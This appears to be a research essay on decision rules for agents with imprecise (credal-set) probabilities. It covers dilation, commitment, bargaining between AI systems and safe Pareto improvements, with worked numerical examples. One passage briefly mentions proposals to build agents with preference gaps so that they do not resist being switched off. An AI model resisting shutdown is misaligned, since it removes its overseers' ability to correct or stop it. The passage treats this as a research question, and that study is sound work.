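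The approval depends on what the later self would otherwise do. If it would decline, or toss a coin after each report (worth 0.025 under every prior), binding passes. But if the agent expects its later self to bet after a match and decline after a mismatch, binding fails, because at r = 0.9 binding is worth 0.05 and not binding is worth 0.225. A rule that permits several acts doesn't determine which one the later self will choose, so the agent has to forecast its own behaviour to know what the default is.

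### Paying not to know

An agent that can't bind itself has a cruder remedy, which is to avoid the information. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bet on a marble drawn from it wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white. Without further information, the bet's expected value is 1. Once the agent learns which urn was selected, the expected value ranges from −1 to 3, and a Gamma-maximin agent refuses the bet. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 1 not to learn which urn it is.

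Like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, the agent treats its later conduct as a fact to plan around, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. An ordinary Bayesian with any one of the agent's priors would welcome the evidence, but Bradley and Steele point out that this assumes the same prior will guide the later choice. In the lamp example, betting after a match has a positive expected value under r = 0.9 but a negative one under r = 0.1. Gamma-maximin judges the bet by its lowest expected value, so the agent can foresee that it will decline the bet even after a match.

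Maximality and E-admissibility cause less trouble. They permit both betting and declining after either report, so the agent doesn't know what it will do. Bradley and Steele therefore give each act a set of values under each prior, one for every combination of later choices that the rule permits. For r = 0.9, hearing the report could be worth any of the four figures in the last column of the table. Suppose the agent can pay 0.01 to bet without hearing the report, an option worth 0.04 under this prior. That is neither above all four figures nor below all of them, so the agent may either pay or listen.

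Their general result is that maximality never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. For any prior in the set, the acts it favours after each possible piece of evidence are all permitted, and by Good's theorem that combination is worth at least as much under that prior as not learning. Not learning therefore can't be better than every combination. The same argument works for E-admissibility. The guarantee is rather weak, because it depends on the best of several combinations and the agent may end up with the worst. But Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for credal sets can give the stronger guarantee that an agent is never permitted to pay to avoid evidence.

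The every-prior rule does no better than Gamma-maximin if the agent applies it to one act at a time. With declining as the default, the agent declines after either report, because the bet is always unfavorable under some prior. It would also approve paying 0.01 to avoid the report. The rule gives a sensible answer in this example only when the agent uses it to compare whole plans before the report arrives.

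### Elga's two bets

Refusing a good bet after either report is like refusing both of Elga's bets, which together guarantee a $5 gain. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, and bet B reverses these payoffs. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%, but the agent's probabilities for H run from 10% to 80%. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets and that its opinion of H will not change between them.

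Elga argues against credal sets by examining rules that might forbid refusing both bets. One rule has the agent always bet by the midpoint of its range, 45%. The agent would then pay exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true, but it is hard to see how evidence too vague to support an exact probability could support an exact price. Another rule narrows the range when the agent acts, so that refusing A leaves it with 60% to 80% and it then takes B. Under that rule, putting on a raincoat would make the agent more confident of rain, even though its choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.

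The remaining proposals take the agent's history into account. When it refuses A, the agent might form a plan to take B, or we might assess the two refusals as a sequence. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Whether she was offered A earlier makes no difference to what she gains or loses by taking or refusing B now. Elga considers a rule against breaking plans about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors if breaking a plan loses her no money.

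One reply is that some rules for credal sets already pass the test. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that a Gamma-maximin agent always takes at least one bet, provided it also knows that it will choose rationally later, keep the same credal set and remember what it did. With a range from 10% to 80%, the agent sees that if it refused A, it would also refuse B, whose expected value alone could be as low as −$7.50, and so end up with nothing. If it accepted A, it would accept B to lock in the $5, since the expected value of A alone could be as low as −$5. So it takes both.

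Maximality and E-admissibility fail even this weaker test. A loses $5 in expectation at 80%, and B loses $7.50 in expectation at 10%, so the agent may refuse both. Gamma-maximin passes because the agent's probabilities don't change between the bets. It still fails in the lamp example, where they do change.

Rinard (2015), in *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities*, replies instead that permissibility can be indeterminate. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every prior, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible under none. If it is permissible under only some priors, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. Refusing both bets is impermissible under every prior, so it is determinately impermissible, but the permissibility of each refusal by itself is indeterminate. This describes well what is wrong with refusing both bets. It is less useful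 to an agent that has refused A and must decide about B, because the permissibility of refusing B is still indeterminate.

The philosopher Sarah Moss allows an agent to act on one prior from its set and later change its mind and act on another, so an agent that refuses both bets may simply have changed its mind. In *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, Seamus Bradley argues that the rules of Moss, Rinard and Rohan Sud all have trouble making sense of an agent that avoids ambiguity over time. Given bets on Ellsberg's urn, such an agent pays a penny extra to bet on red, whose chance it knows to be one third, rather than on blue. The next day, it pays a penny extra to bet on "blue or yellow", whose chance it knows to be two thirds, rather than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if blue's chance is below one third, and the second only if it is above one third.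 No single prior supports both, yet choices like these were among the original reasons for having credal sets.

Binding offers a different way out. Chandler points out in a footnote that Elga's agent never gets to choose between "take both" and "refuse both", and that rationality can't require the power to bind oneself, which the agent may lack. An AI agent might have that power. If it could commit to both bets at the start, it would end up $5 better off under every prior than if it refused both. Elga's objection to plans would not apply either, because a bound agent has no second decision to make about bet B and so, unlike Sally, needs no reason to stick to its plan.

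### Choosing whole plans

The best-developed rule of this kind comes from work on shutting AI systems down. Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents that have no preference between certain outcomes, so that they don't resist being switched off. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with such gaps in their preferences would choose plans that are worse by their own preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen replies with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent may follow any currently acceptable plan unless another currently acceptable plan was strictly better from an earlier standpoint.

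The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Strong Maximality, an agent first discards any option it likes less than another, then any option it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. In the dynamic version, the agent also takes earlier options into account. In Chicken, this stops an agent with the wide set from moving from conditional to firm and then to flexible, because the agent evaluates each route through the problem as a whole and conditional was available from the start.

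Petersen tests Dynamic Strong Maximality with three kinds of agent. A naive agent picks its favourite plan afresh at every step. It never ends up carrying out a plan that is worse than another available one, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices, gets the same guarantee without that restriction. A resolute agent picks a plan once and carries it out even when a later step looks bad, which makes the guarantee almost trivial. Resoluteness is close to what AI researchers call updatelessness.

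The proofs assume exact probabilities and gaps only in what the agent values, so they are not enough for dilation. Whether the agent hears "match" or "mismatch", it finds both betting and declining acceptable. Declining after a match belongs to two plans, "never bet" and "bet only after a mismatch", and only the first is worse than "always bet" under every prior. An agent that decides afterwards which plan it was following can therefore justify declining after either report, and so in effect never bet. To avoid this, it has to choose a plan before the report and keep to it. It can do so unaided if its resolve is reliable, but it needs a commitment if it can't trust its later self.

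Some worry that sticking to plans removes the indecision that the credal set was meant to express. An agent that has settled on "bet only after a match" acts like one that thinks the lamp is probably on. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves the problem to the first moment, when the agent picks a plan and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Both descriptions seem right. The agent's beliefs remain open after its conduct is settled, but this may be hard to detect from outside if the agent acts only once on each question.

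### What a report is worth to an agent with a plan

Free information stops being harmful once the agent chooses a policy, which fixes in advance how it will respond to each report. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) measures the value of information as the value of the best policy with it minus the value of the best fixed act without it. Under Gamma-maximin, the report about the lamp is worth 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, whereas it is worth −0.05 to an agent that decides after hearing it. Iskandar proves that perfect information never has negative value under Gamma-maximin when the agent chooses a policy in this way. The same is true of a partial report, since a policy can always ignore it.

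Iskandar distinguishes this figure from the range of values that the separate priors give. Suppose the agent in Chicken can learn its counterpart's type before choosing to be firm or flexible. Its expected payoff is then 5 − 4q. The knowledge is worth 0.5 at q = 0.05, about 1.67 at q = 1/6, and 1.2 at q = 0.40. Its value is lowest at an end of the wide set and highest inside it, where the choice between firm and flexible is closest. This fits Iskandar's result that the value of perfect information is a concave function of the prior. An investigation that lowers the agent's payoff by less than 0.5 is therefore worthwhile under every prior in the set.

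The Gamma-maximin value in this case is 3.4 − 2.2 = 1.2, which falls inside the range, but in other cases it can fall outside. Suppose the agent can choose between two free bets, one that pays 1 if the lamp is on and one that pays 1 if it is off. Each has a floor of 0.1, and knowing the lamp's state guarantees 1, so the knowledge is worth 0.9. Under any single prior, it is worth at most 0.5. If the agent could toss a coin to choose between the bets, its floor without the knowledge would be 0.5, and the knowledge would be worth 0.5. Iskandar therefore treats the decision rule and the list of permitted acts as part of the question. Maximality and E-admissibility can each permit several policies, so they need a further convention to yield one number. Bradley and Steele's sets of values are a way to compare acts without such a number.

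### Must some prior favour the plan?

"Always bet" is the best plan when r is between 0.45 and 0.55, so it is best under some prior in the agent's set. Suppose the agent then learns that the machine's lamp is never close to evenly balanced, and rules out every value of r between 0.44 and 0.56. "Always bet" still gains 0.05 over "never bet" under every remaining prior. But it is no longer the best plan under any of them, because betting only after a mismatch is better when r is 0.44 or less, and betting only after a match is better when r is 0.56 or more.

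People who accept choosing by plans disagree about whether this matters. On the stricter view, an agent whose plan avoids dominated outcomes acts on every question as if it had one particular prior, and it should find that prior reasonable. The agent might have to bet on almost anything, so its plan in effect contains odds for every question, and it should not bet at odds it has ruled out. On the looser view, the single prior is only a mathematical summary of the agent's behaviour. "Always bet" looks like the choice of an agent with r = 0.5, but the agent can choose it without believing that r is 0.5.

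In this example the looser view seems better. Under the stricter one, the agent would have to bet either only after a match or only after a mismatch. Each of those plans loses up to 0.175 under some of the remaining priors, and no lottery between them beats "always bet" under every remaining prior. The two views agree when the credal set is closed and convex and the agent can randomise over plans, because maximality and E-admissibility then permit the same plans.

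Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that an agent can avoid dominated strategies either by adopting one exact prior or by keeping a credal set and following Dynamic Strong Maximality. An appeal to good results therefore won't settle the choice between them, which takes other principles, such as simplicity or the view that an agent's beliefs should be no more exact than its evidence.

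### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

The commitment to bet passed because the coin was fair under every prior. But the agent may not have considered that whoever offers the bet might also have chosen the coin. If the coin lands heads only 40% of the time, "always bet" loses 0.05. Agreement among priors does not protect against a possibility that all of them omit, and an agent in a commitment race may bind itself before it has considered many possibilities.

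If an agent is certain that either X or Y is true, ordinary learning from evidence it can describe can't give any probability to a third possibility, Z. When the agent thinks of Z, it has to set a new prior over X, Y and Z. A popular principle, reverse Bayesianism, would preserve the ratios between the old probabilities. But it doesn't determine Z's probability, and it can fail if thinking of Z also affects how likely X is relative to Y.

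Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal for agents that follow the plan that was best by their prior. When such an agent thinks of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of that possibility, and follows the plan that is best by that prior. It still ignores ordinary evidence when choosing the plan. The main example is another game of Chicken, in which a predictor who can foresee Alice's whole policy moves first and Alice responds. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if the predictor dares and she gives way, and −10 if they crash.

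A normal predictor dares only if it foresees that Alice would give way. At first she knows of no other kind, so her best policy is to dare even if the predictor dares, because a normal predictor will foresee this and not dare. A "crazy" predictor dares no matter what. Let c be the probability of a crazy predictor in the prior that Alice thinks she should have had. Always daring is worth −10c and giving way to a dare is worth −1, so she should give way if c is above 1/10.

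Now the predictor dares, and this makes Alice think of crazy predictors for the first time. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her policy, and she crashes when the predictor is crazy. If she is open-minded, she sets a new prior. Suppose it gives normal and crazy predictors equal weight. Always daring is then worth −5, so she gives way and gets −1. She decides this by asking only which policy would have been best from the start, not by reasoning that a normal predictor would have swerved and so this one must be crazy.

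A normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees that a dare will make Alice think of crazy predictors and give way, so it dares and she gets −1. A closed-minded Alice would have got 0. A second version of the rule prevents this by letting Alice revise her policy only if the revision would not make her exploitable in this way. Otherwise she keeps to a policy that was acceptable before. In this game she would have to go on daring, with an expected loss of 5 by her improved prior. So Alice can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by her improved prior. The proposal favours the first version, which allows some exploitation.

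Critics reply that this restarts the race. If Alice changes her policy whenever she thinks of a new kind of opponent, others have a reason to become new kinds of opponent and make sure she notices. Defenders answer that others can only make her aware of things she would have wanted to know. If she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, she would have given way then too, and normal predictors would have used that in the same way.

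This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the possibilities Alice learns about are a fair sample of those she was missing. An adversary will mention the possibilities that would make her yield and keep quiet about those that would make her stand firm. Alice could reserve some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of", which would make her slower to bind herself, but she would still have to decide what to do once she learned what that something was.

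The proposal also needs a single value of c. If Alice thinks c could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.30, a policy of always daring is worth between −0.5 and −3. Under gamma-maximin she should give way, and under the every-prior rule she should keep whichever policy is the default.

### When the credal set has grown

Suppose an agent with the narrow set binds itself to dare. It later realises that some developers may have built systems that, on principle, never yield, and its set grows into the wide set. Adding priors can lower a commitment's smallest gain but never raise it. Here the smallest gain from firm falls from 0.2 to −2.8, so the agent would no longer make this commitment.

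Whether the agent should now release itself, if it can, depends on which option it treats as the default. If the default is being bound, it stays bound, like the agent whose previous version had bound it, because some priors still favour firm. If it repeats the original test with the larger set of priors, as the open-minded agent does, the default is flexible, so firm fails and the agent releases itself. Repeating the original test seems right. The case for binding was that no reasonable prior counted against it, and that is no longer true. If the agent stayed bound because some prior still favours it, it would be accepting a standard it rejected when deciding whether to bind itself.

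Both ways of asking sometimes give the same answer. A new possibility may lead the agent to discard its old priors as well as add new ones, because the old ones were based on too low an estimate of how many counterparts are stubborn. If the new set runs from q = 0.20 to q = 0.40, flexible beats firm under every prior, and even an agent that treats its commitment as the default should leave it.

A truly binding commitment can't be undone by a later change of mind, so the agent has to provide for revision when it binds itself. It could bind itself to dare unless it thinks of a kind of counterpart it had not considered and the commitment fails the original test on the enlarged set. Suppose, generously, that this clause releases the agent in time against every stubborn counterpart. Suppose also that a share f of responsive counterparts can trigger it by dropping the right hint and then daring.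 The agent gets 1 from those and 5 from the rest, so the revisable commitment is worth

(1 − q)(5 − 4f) + q.

This exceeds flexible's value by (2 − 4f)(1 − q), so the revisable commitment passes the every-prior rule on either set if fewer than half of the responsive counterparts can exploit it. If one in eight can, it is worth 4.5 − 3.5q and beats firm under every prior in both sets. These figures are illustrative. The agent would have to estimate f while knowing little about what it might later think of.

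The agent could also let a revision apply only to later encounters. A counterpart that raises a new possibility would then gain nothing from it in the current encounter, though one that expects to meet the agent again might still gain later. But the agent would crash the first time it met a stubborn counterpart it had not foreseen, getting −9 instead of the 1 it would have got by giving way.

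## Bargaining over a surplus

In Chicken, an agent can only dare or swerve, but an agent bargaining over a surplus also has to choose how much to demand, and two agents that bind themselves to large demands can both end up with nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on conflict between AI systems, describes such a case in its research agenda of April 2026. Two AIs bargain over a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Checking what the other has done takes time. If both lock in their demands before either finishes checking, the demands total 120% and neither successor can back down.

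Each AI had a sensible reason to lock in a demand for 60%. If its rival had not yet committed, the rival would have to choose between 40% and nothing. This is like the firm option discussed earlier, except that the risk is incompatible demands instead of a crash.

An agent can add a clause that revokes its demand if the other side has locked in an incompatible one, but a rival that reads the clause can lock in 80%, trigger the release and leave the agent with 20%. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI that foresees this may prefer to keep its demand unconditional. If both sides reason this way, their demands again total 120% of the surplus.

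### Counterparts that react to the commitment

The conditional commitment in Chicken has the same weakness. Its value of 3.5 − 2.5q assumes that three in eight responsive counterparts exploit the exception by binding themselves first. If that share is e instead, the agent expects 5 − 4e against responsive counterparts, and the commitment's gain over staying flexible is

(1 − q)(2 − 4e).

| Share that exploit the exception (e) | Gain over flexible at q = 0.05 | Gain over flexible at q = 0.40 |
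|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| 1 | −1.90 | −1.20 |

The commitment passes the every-prior rule only if e is at most 0.5 under every prior and below 0.5 under at least one. The value of q affects how much the agent gains or loses, but not which of the two happens.

There is reason to expect a high e. If the counterpart's payoffs mirror the agent's, it gets 5 by exploiting the exception and 1 by giving way. Any responsive counterpart that can bind itself and prove it in time will want to, so e depends mostly on how many can. Better tools for making commitments credible make the agent's clause easier to believe, but they also raise e. If every responsive counterpart can exploit the clause, the conditional commitment is worth 1 whatever q is.

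The agent may learn little about this from past encounters. If none of its earlier counterparts faced such a clause, none could have exploited one, and the record would contain no exploitation whether e was 0 or 1. So the priors have to cover how others would react to each commitment, as well as how they behave when no agent has bound itself.

If the agent adds this doubt to the wide set by letting e range from 0.2 to 0.6, the conditional commitment loses 0.38 under one of the priors, so the every-prior rule leaves the agent flexible. Gamma-maximin also selects flexible, because the conditional commitment's lowest expected payoff is now 1.96 and flexible's is 2.2. Maximality and E-admissibility permit firm, flexible and conditional, since each is best under some combination of q and e.

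### What a demand can guarantee

An agent that cannot predict at all how a rational rival will react might ask how much it can guarantee itself. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, answers this question for two parties dividing a surplus of 1. The agent first announces a path of demands, one for every future moment. It then becomes bound to that path with probability ε, and only the agent knows whether it is bound. Either side can accept the other's demand at any time, and delay reduces the value of the surplus at discount rate r.

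The agent knows only two things about its rival's beliefs and plans: the rival maximises its expected payoff under some belief about the agent, and that belief assigns a probability of at least ε to the agent being bound.

In Wolitzky's solution, the agent opens with a demand d and raises it at the rate r to compensate for delay, so a late agreement is worth as much to the agent as an immediate one. Four steps give the largest d that the agent can guarantee.

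1. The agent should keep to its announced demand even if it turns out to be free. After a departure, nothing limits what the rival may believe, so nothing limits how badly the agent may do.
2. The most harmful belief is the one that makes the rival hold out longest. Under it, the agent is bound with probability exactly ε, and otherwise it will sooner or later give up the whole surplus. The rate at which the rival expects this to happen is just high enough to make waiting worthwhile. At a lower rate, the rival would accept straight away. At a higher rate, the agent's continued firmness would be stronger evidence that it was bound, and the rival would accept sooner.
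3. When the demand has reached D, waiting costs the rival r(1 − D) through delay and rD through the growth of the demand, which comes to r. If the agent gives up, the rival gains D. The rate that makes waiting just worthwhile is therefore r/D.
4. Adding up these rates from the start until time T gives (1 − exp(−rT))/d. The rival becomes certain that the agent is bound when this total reaches −ln ε, which happens when exp(−rT) = 1 + d ln ε. The demand reaches the whole surplus when exp(−rT) = d. If certainty comes first, the rival accepts, because further delay would only cost it more. This requires 1 + d ln ε > d.

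Rearranging, the agent can guarantee any share below

1/(1 − ln ε).

Wolitzky proves that no other path of demands guarantees more. The next table compares this path with flat demands, which stay the same however long the bargaining lasts.

| Probability of being bound (ε) | Growing demand | Best flat demand | Flat demand for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 12% | 2% |
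| 0.001 | 13% | 5% | almost 0 |

The guaranteed share falls slowly as ε falls, and even a one in a million chance of being bound secures about 7%. A modest demand makes up for low credibility because it gives the rival less to gain by waiting. The rival will then wait only if it expects the agent to give up at a faster rate, so each moment the agent holds firm is stronger evidence that it is bound. Flat demands do about 2.7 times worse when ε is small. The locked demand for 60% does worst unless the rival already has good reason to believe it.

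The agent's share is safe even if delay destroys most of the surplus. With ε = 0.1 and an opening demand of 30%, the rival may hold out until 69% of the value is gone. The agent still gets its 30%, and the rival gets less than 1%.

Overestimating ε also hurts the agent. Suppose it opens at 30% when ε is really 0.09, which supports an opening demand of only 29.3%. Its demand then reaches the whole surplus before the rival is certain. From then on, the rival gets nothing by accepting and may as well refuse for ever, so the agent's guarantee drops to zero. An agent that has only a range for ε should therefore base its opening demand on the lowest value in the range.

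The figures also depend on both sides being equally patient. If the agent's discount rate is twice the rival's, its guarantee at ε = 0.1 falls from 30% to about 13%. If the agent's rate is half the rival's, the guarantee rises to about 54%. The guarantee doesn't rise if the agent knows more about the rival's rationality (that the rival knows the agent is rational, and so on).

If the rival is bound too, the agent cannot guarantee itself a positive share, because the rival may have announced that it will take everything. Wolitzky therefore multiplies the guarantee by the probability that the rival is not bound. Two parties that are each bound with probability 0.1 can each guarantee themselves 27% of the surplus. The best path of demands stays the same, but it offers no protection if both parties have bound themselves to demanding too much.

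To compare the four rules, suppose that ε = 0.1, the rival is free, and an agent that does not bind itself will receive a settled share of 25%. An agent that keeps to the growing demand gets 30% in present value whenever the rival accepts, so it can treat this option as a sure 30%. The flat demand for 60% is worth between 2% and 60%, depending on the rival's beliefs.

- Under the every-prior rule, the agent may bind itself to the growing demand but not to the flat one.
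- Gamma-maximin requires the growing demand.
- Maximality and E-admissibility rule out the settled 25%, which is always worse than the growing demand. They permit either demand, because the flat one is best if the rival gives in quickly.

If the settled share were 40%, the every-prior rule and Gamma-maximin would both require the agent to take it. The other two rules would permit either the settled share or the flat demand. If as many as 40% of rivals might be bound, as at the top of the wide set, the growing demand would guarantee only 18%. The every-prior rule would then rule out that demand even if the settled share were 25%.

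One can fairly object that the worst belief is strange, since the rival has to expect the agent to surrender everything, at a rate that happens to make waiting barely worthwhile. Wolitzky replies that it may be impossible to learn a rival's beliefs, especially when the parties bargain only once. That fits an AI that meets an unfamiliar system, but an agent with any real evidence about its rival can probably ask for more.

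### Agreements that no prior opposes

Two parties can also reduce what a failed negotiation will cost them, before they negotiate over shares. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off however they would otherwise have bargained. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. (Surrogate goals, which draw threats towards something whose loss does not hurt the agent's principal, are one kind of SPI.)

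An ordinary compromise is harder to reach because the parties have to agree on what would happen without it. Two drivers in Chicken could toss a coin to decide who gets to dare, which gives each an expected payoff of 3. But a driver that expects the other to swerve will refuse, because it expects to get 5 by daring, and a driver that doesn't expect the other to swerve may pretend that it does.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by adding one action to Chicken with the same payoffs. The other driver can concede, which gives the agent 8 and itself 0 whatever the agent does. It would never concede unprompted, because swerving always gives it more. Before they play, the two drivers agree to a token game in which each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper and both reveal their slips at once. The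 slips determine what the drivers must then do and who pays whom.

If the agent's slip reads "dare" and the other driver's reads "swerve", the other driver concedes and the agent gives it 3 of the 8, leaving the agent with 5 and the other driver with 3. If both slips read "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

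| | The other's slip: swerve | The other's slip: dare |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's slip: dare | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| The agent's slip: swerve | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |

Every payoff v in the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5. Firm is now worth 5 − 7q and flexible is worth 4 − q.

| q | Firm, original game | Firm, token game | Flexible, original game | Flexible, token game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 4.65 | 2.9 | 3.95 |
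| 0.15 | 2.9 | 3.95 | 2.7 | 3.85 |
| 1/6 | 2.67 | 3.83 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| 0.40 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The agent does at least as well in the token game as in the original game at every q from 0 to 1, whichever option it would have chosen. Signing the agreement therefore passes the every-prior rule on both the wide set and the narrow set. Maximality and E-admissibility rule out refusing, and under Gamma-maximin the lowest expected payoff from staying flexible on the wide set rises from 2.2 to 3.6. The two options still have equal expected payoffs at q = 1/6, so the drivers can sign without agreeing on how common stubborn counterparts are or on who ought to give way.

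### Will they play the new game like the old one?

The argument assumes that both parties play the token game as they would have played the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld break this into two assumptions. Players never use an action that is always worse than another, and they play two games alike if each player's payoffs in one are a positive multiple of those in the other plus a constant. The second assumption is reasonable for agents that maximise expected utility, since halving every payoff and adding 2.5 never changes which option is best. It is also reasonable for agents that follow any of the four rules for credal sets.

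More of the other counterparts may dare in the token game, because they lose 2 in a crash instead of 9. An agent that stays flexible is no worse off, since it gets at least 3 in the token game even if every counterpart dares, and it could never expect more than 3 in the original game. A firm agent could be worse off. If signing raises the share of stubborn counterparts from q to some higher value, the agent gains only if that value is less than 2q.

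The agent might also become bolder itself. Signing and then daring is worth 5 − 7q, which is at least as much as the original default of 3 − 2q at every q up to 0.40. On the wide set, signing and then daring therefore passes the every-prior rule when compared with the original default, even though daring alone failed by 2.8. But once the token game is available, the agent should compare daring with staying flexible in that game, and daring fails again.

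Counterparts can foresee this temptation. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and expects parties to join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It is still working out what they would check. One candidate condition is that an agent's demands don't depend on whether its counterpart takes part. A stricter one is that they don't depend on whether the agent expected it to. Under the stricter condition, an agent that uses a surrogate goal may have to adopt it before making any other bargaining commitments. By the time it sets its demands, it then already has something to lose from threats against that goal, so it has no reason to inflate them.

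### How often an improvement exists

The token game creates value because the other driver's concession yields a total payoff of 8, while the best outcomes in ordinary Chicken total 6. Without that extra action, payments between the drivers achieve nothing. Three of the four outcomes already total 6, so neither driver can gain in those unless the other loses. The new payoffs also can't improve the crash while leaving those three outcomes unchanged and keeping the pattern of the original game.

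Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the drivers can still benefit by bringing in an outsider. The drivers agree to avoid the crash whatever is written on their slips, and to make payments that leave each with what the original game would have given. When both slips read "dare", avoiding the crash raises their total payoff from −18 to 6, which leaves a surplus of 24. They sell the right to this surplus to the outsider in advance and split the price. If each dares with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. The buyer needs a view about how likely a crash is, but the drivers don't. The drivers must also make no other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.

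In an earlier example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. They improve on every outcome without any payments by agreeing to lotteries over moves that neither would have made alone. Each country can check afterwards whether the other did what the token game required. This makes such agreements attractive for AI systems, because checking them doesn't require working out how a neural network reached its decision.

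To see how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with three to nine actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Type of agreement | Games with an SPI | Games where only one player can gain | Mean gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 0.044 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, with the option to destroy value | 10.6% | 2.6% | 0.049 |
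| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 0.151 |
| New goals for the players' delegates | 6.4% | 0% | 0.042 |
| New goals for delegates, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 0.053 |

Destroying value can help when one player's outcome can only improve if the other's payoff also rises. The other player must then give up the extra payoff so that the game still matches the original.

Payments make the largest difference, but mostly in games where only one side can gain. The other side loses nothing by signing an agreement in these games, but has no reason to put effort into reaching one. Where both sides can gain but want different SPIs, they must also bargain over which SPI to adopt. With token games and payments, a player gets on average only 9% of its best possible gain under the other's favourite SPI, and 62% under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise. These figures come from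 randomly generated games, which differ from real disputes, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often AIs will find an SPI.

### Programs that renegotiate

A token game requires both sides to sign before they play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) instead builds the improvement into programs that the two sides submit separately and that can read each other's code. In the paper's example, two AI assistants have to pick the same one of three meeting slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen if each side is confident that the other will give way and so submits a program that always insists on its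 own favourite slot.

A renegotiation program starts from the program its owner would have submitted anyway. If the other program also renegotiates, the first works out what the two original programs would have done. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes something better for both, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Otherwise they act as the original programs would have. In the example, both could propose the third slot.

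Proposals might fail to match, which would bring back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on what the other offers. They prove that, under certain beliefs, each side loses nothing by offering enough outcomes to guarantee both players a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In ordinary Chicken, the efficient outcomes give a driver 5, 3 or 1, so the minimum is 1.

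Settling for 1 each, when both could have had 3, removes a responsive counterpart's incentive to dare. If two bound drivers could turn their crash into 3 each, the counterpart would get 3 by daring and only 1 by swerving, so it would dare. With a fallback of 1, it gets 1 either way. This makes renegotiation safer than a clause that simply revokes the agent's demand, which a rival can use to take most of the surplus.

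Suppose that a share s of the stubborn counterparts in Chicken renegotiate, and that responsive ones still swerve when they have nothing to gain by daring. Binding itself to dare and to renegotiate then gains the agent

2 − 12q + 10sq

over staying flexible. On the wide set, this passes the every-prior rule if s is at least 0.7. If all stubborn counterparts renegotiate, the commitment is worth 5 − 4q, as much as if the agent had learned its counterpart's type for free.

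The results depend on strong conditions. Each program must be able to read the other exactly and recognise whether it has the right structure. Both sides must submit their programs at the same time and know each other's payoffs. Each side must be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. For an agent with a credal set, that certainty has to hold under every prior. If, under one prior, few others renegotiate and some bargain harder against anyone who does, renegotiation may fail the every-prior rule.

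DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open what happens when one side moves first, since its choice of program might then reveal something about its position. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that when a fallback is guaranteed, the other side has little to lose by making more aggressive proposals. Attaching conditions to the fallback may fix this, but nobody has yet shown it formally.

An agent can also rule out such agreements by accident. If it locks a successor into demanding 60% and allows no exceptions, the successor can't renegotiate even when both sides would gain. The agent loses little by allowing an exception for SPIs that give a rival no more than the rival could get by conceding.

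### Agreeing before the odds are known

Unlike SPIs, some agreements fix the parties' shares, and a few of these are easiest to reach while nobody knows who is ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of the United States and China, each of which might use advanced AI to gain a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0.

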